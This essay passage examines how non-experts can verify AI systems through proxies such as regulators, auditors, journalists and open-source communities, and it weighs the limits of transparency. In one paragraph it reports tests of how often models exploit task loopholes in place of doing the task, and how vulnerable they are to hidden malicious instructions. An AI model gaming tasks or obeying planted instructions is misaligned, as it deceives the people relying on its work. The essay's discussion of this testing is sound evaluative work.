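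Neuronpedia, the public website with readouts for open models, requires even less work from visitors because much of it is already done. Each unit inside a model has its own page, so a journalist who doubts a label can send an expert a link to the same evidence. Neither service lets people look inside a closed chatbot or a lender's private model.

### Checking by proxy

Most people will never use either service, and don't need to if someone competent checks for them. Public authorities have the strongest powers. Under the amended AI Act, national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain the documents the Act requires, in accessible language, when they need them for their work. An equality body could use this power on behalf of applicants born abroad who don't know they share a complaint. But many of those documents aren't required until the high-risk rules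 apply.

The EU's AI Office can appoint independent experts and auditors for the systems it supervises directly. It can fine companies that give it misleading information and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on those that refuse an inspection.

Private testers usually have less power and more complicated interests. UA.News' *Моделі OpenAI й Anthropic рідше обходять систему оцінювання* describes tests by the start-up Gray Swan of how often models exploit loopholes in a task instead of doing it. Rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the conclusions, but it has also developed 12 other safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it rates. The results show no sign of favouritism, since Nvidia's models were among the most likely to exploit loopholes and the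 most vulnerable to hidden malicious instructions. Gray Swan announced the connection, so readers can at least take it into account.

Journalists can investigate without a company's permission, but they can also get the analysis wrong. For example, Rudin disputes ProPublica's claim that the court tool COMPAS depended on race. Rudin and others could check the claim because ProPublica had published its data and methods. Any error would have been much harder to correct if ProPublica had published only its conclusion.

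Open-source communities work in a similar way. For example, a programmer rebuilt Anthropic's Jacobian lens from its description and checked the arithmetic. But these communities examine what interests them. According to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026), the platform Hugging Face has 2.5 million public models and 13 million users, or about five users per model. Most of those models have probably never been seriously examined, and a lender's software is even less likely to attract volunteers.

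A non-expert can also ask an AI assistant to read the system card for her. Wan and colleagues did something similar, using an AI agent to search for information about six companies. The agent found material the team might otherwise have missed, but people still had to check every item.

An applicant could do the same on a smaller scale by asking for the page number behind each claim and reading those pages. This catches invented claims but not omissions, since she can't learn from those pages that page 212 was more important. Asking a second assistant from a different company what the first one left out would help, though both might miss the same thing. She would also be unwise to rely on a company's own chatbot for an account of that company's faults.

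### What a non-expert can verify about a proxy

A person who relies on a proxy has exchanged a technical question for a question about trust. She needs answers to several questions about the proxy, and can follow the answers without any training in machine learning:

- *Who pays, and who can stop publication?* An auditor whose contract lets the lender keep a bad report secret will only ever publish good ones.
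- *What did the proxy examine?* A test through a chat window can't support a claim about everything the model is able to do, and a test of last year's version may say little about this year's.
- *What would have counted as a failure?* "We found no concerns" means little if no result would have caused concern.
- *How good is the proxy at finding faults?* The best evidence comes from systems in which somebody has deliberately planted some.
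- *Can someone else repeat the work?* This takes published methods and, where possible, data.
- *What happens after a bad result?* If nobody has to correct the system, the applicant gains only the knowledge that it was unfair.

An auditor's skill at finding faults deserves particular attention because a reassuring report from a poor auditor looks the same as one from a good auditor. Suppose 20 of every 100 lending systems discriminate. Both auditors wrongly accuse 5% of the fair systems, but the good auditor catches 80% of the unfair ones and the poor auditor only 10%.

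| | Good auditor | Poor auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair systems cleared by mistake | 4 | 18 |
| Fair systems correctly cleared | 76 | 76 |
| Share of cleared systems that are unfair | 5% | 19% |

After a clean report from the poor auditor, the chance that a system discriminates is still close to the original 20%. A consumer group could find out which kind of auditor it had by submitting ten scorecards, after planting a faulty line in some of them. The group would need an expert to design convincing faults, but anyone could count how many the auditor caught.

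The group would then be trusting that expert, so the problem never disappears entirely, but it shrinks when several proxies with different interests examine the same system. If the lender's auditor and a tenants' association both find the scorecard fair, the applicant has better evidence than either could give her alone.

### Transparency as an ideal

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that people expect too much of transparency. They list ten of its limitations, several of which closely fit the cases above.

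Ananny and Crawford argue that disclosure achieves little if nobody has the power to act on it. CK won a final judgment in October 2019, but more than five years later judges were still deciding what the agency had to tell her. Ananny and Crawford also complain that transparency leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and act on it. Few people would go to court repeatedly, as CK did, over €10 a month.

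They warn that people can see a system without understanding it, which is true of Apertus, and that an organisation can hide important information among everything else it discloses. A system card of several hundred pages can have this effect even if nobody intended it. Systems also change faster than people can report on them. The 2025 Index took its team a year, and in October 2026 Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) was still reporting the Index's scores as news, although companies had since released new flagship models.

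Ananny and Crawford prefer to look across a system rather than inside it, examining the people, institutions and rules that make it work as well as the code. In CK's case, that would mean asking why a phone company relied on the agency's score for so small a contract, and why the city accepted the agency's answer. These are good questions, and nobody could answer them from a readout of the model. But looking across a system also requires facts that somebody has to disclose, such as who approved the threshold and what the lender told its clerks. Their criticism is therefore a much stronger argument against relying on disclosure alone than against requiring it.

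Disclosure can also do harm. A company that publishes its weights can't take them back if people use the model for crime, and a detailed account of its monitoring may help others evade it. Publishing a lender's past loan files would expose its customers. The expert in CK's case faced the same problem with the list of other people's scores, which would have let CK check her own. Applicants may also game a published rule, though Rudin argues that a good rule rewards only real improvements.

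These drawbacks are mostly reasons not to publish everything to everyone. Ananny and Crawford themselves reject the choice between total secrecy and total openness as false. The Court of Justice takes a middle course for trade secrets and other people's data. The agency gives the disputed material to a court or authority, which decides how much CK may see. Developers could likewise let vetted auditors examine a model's activations without releasing the weights, or search its training data without copying it. CK would still need some evidence that the people with access had checked properly, which she could get without learning anything about another customer.
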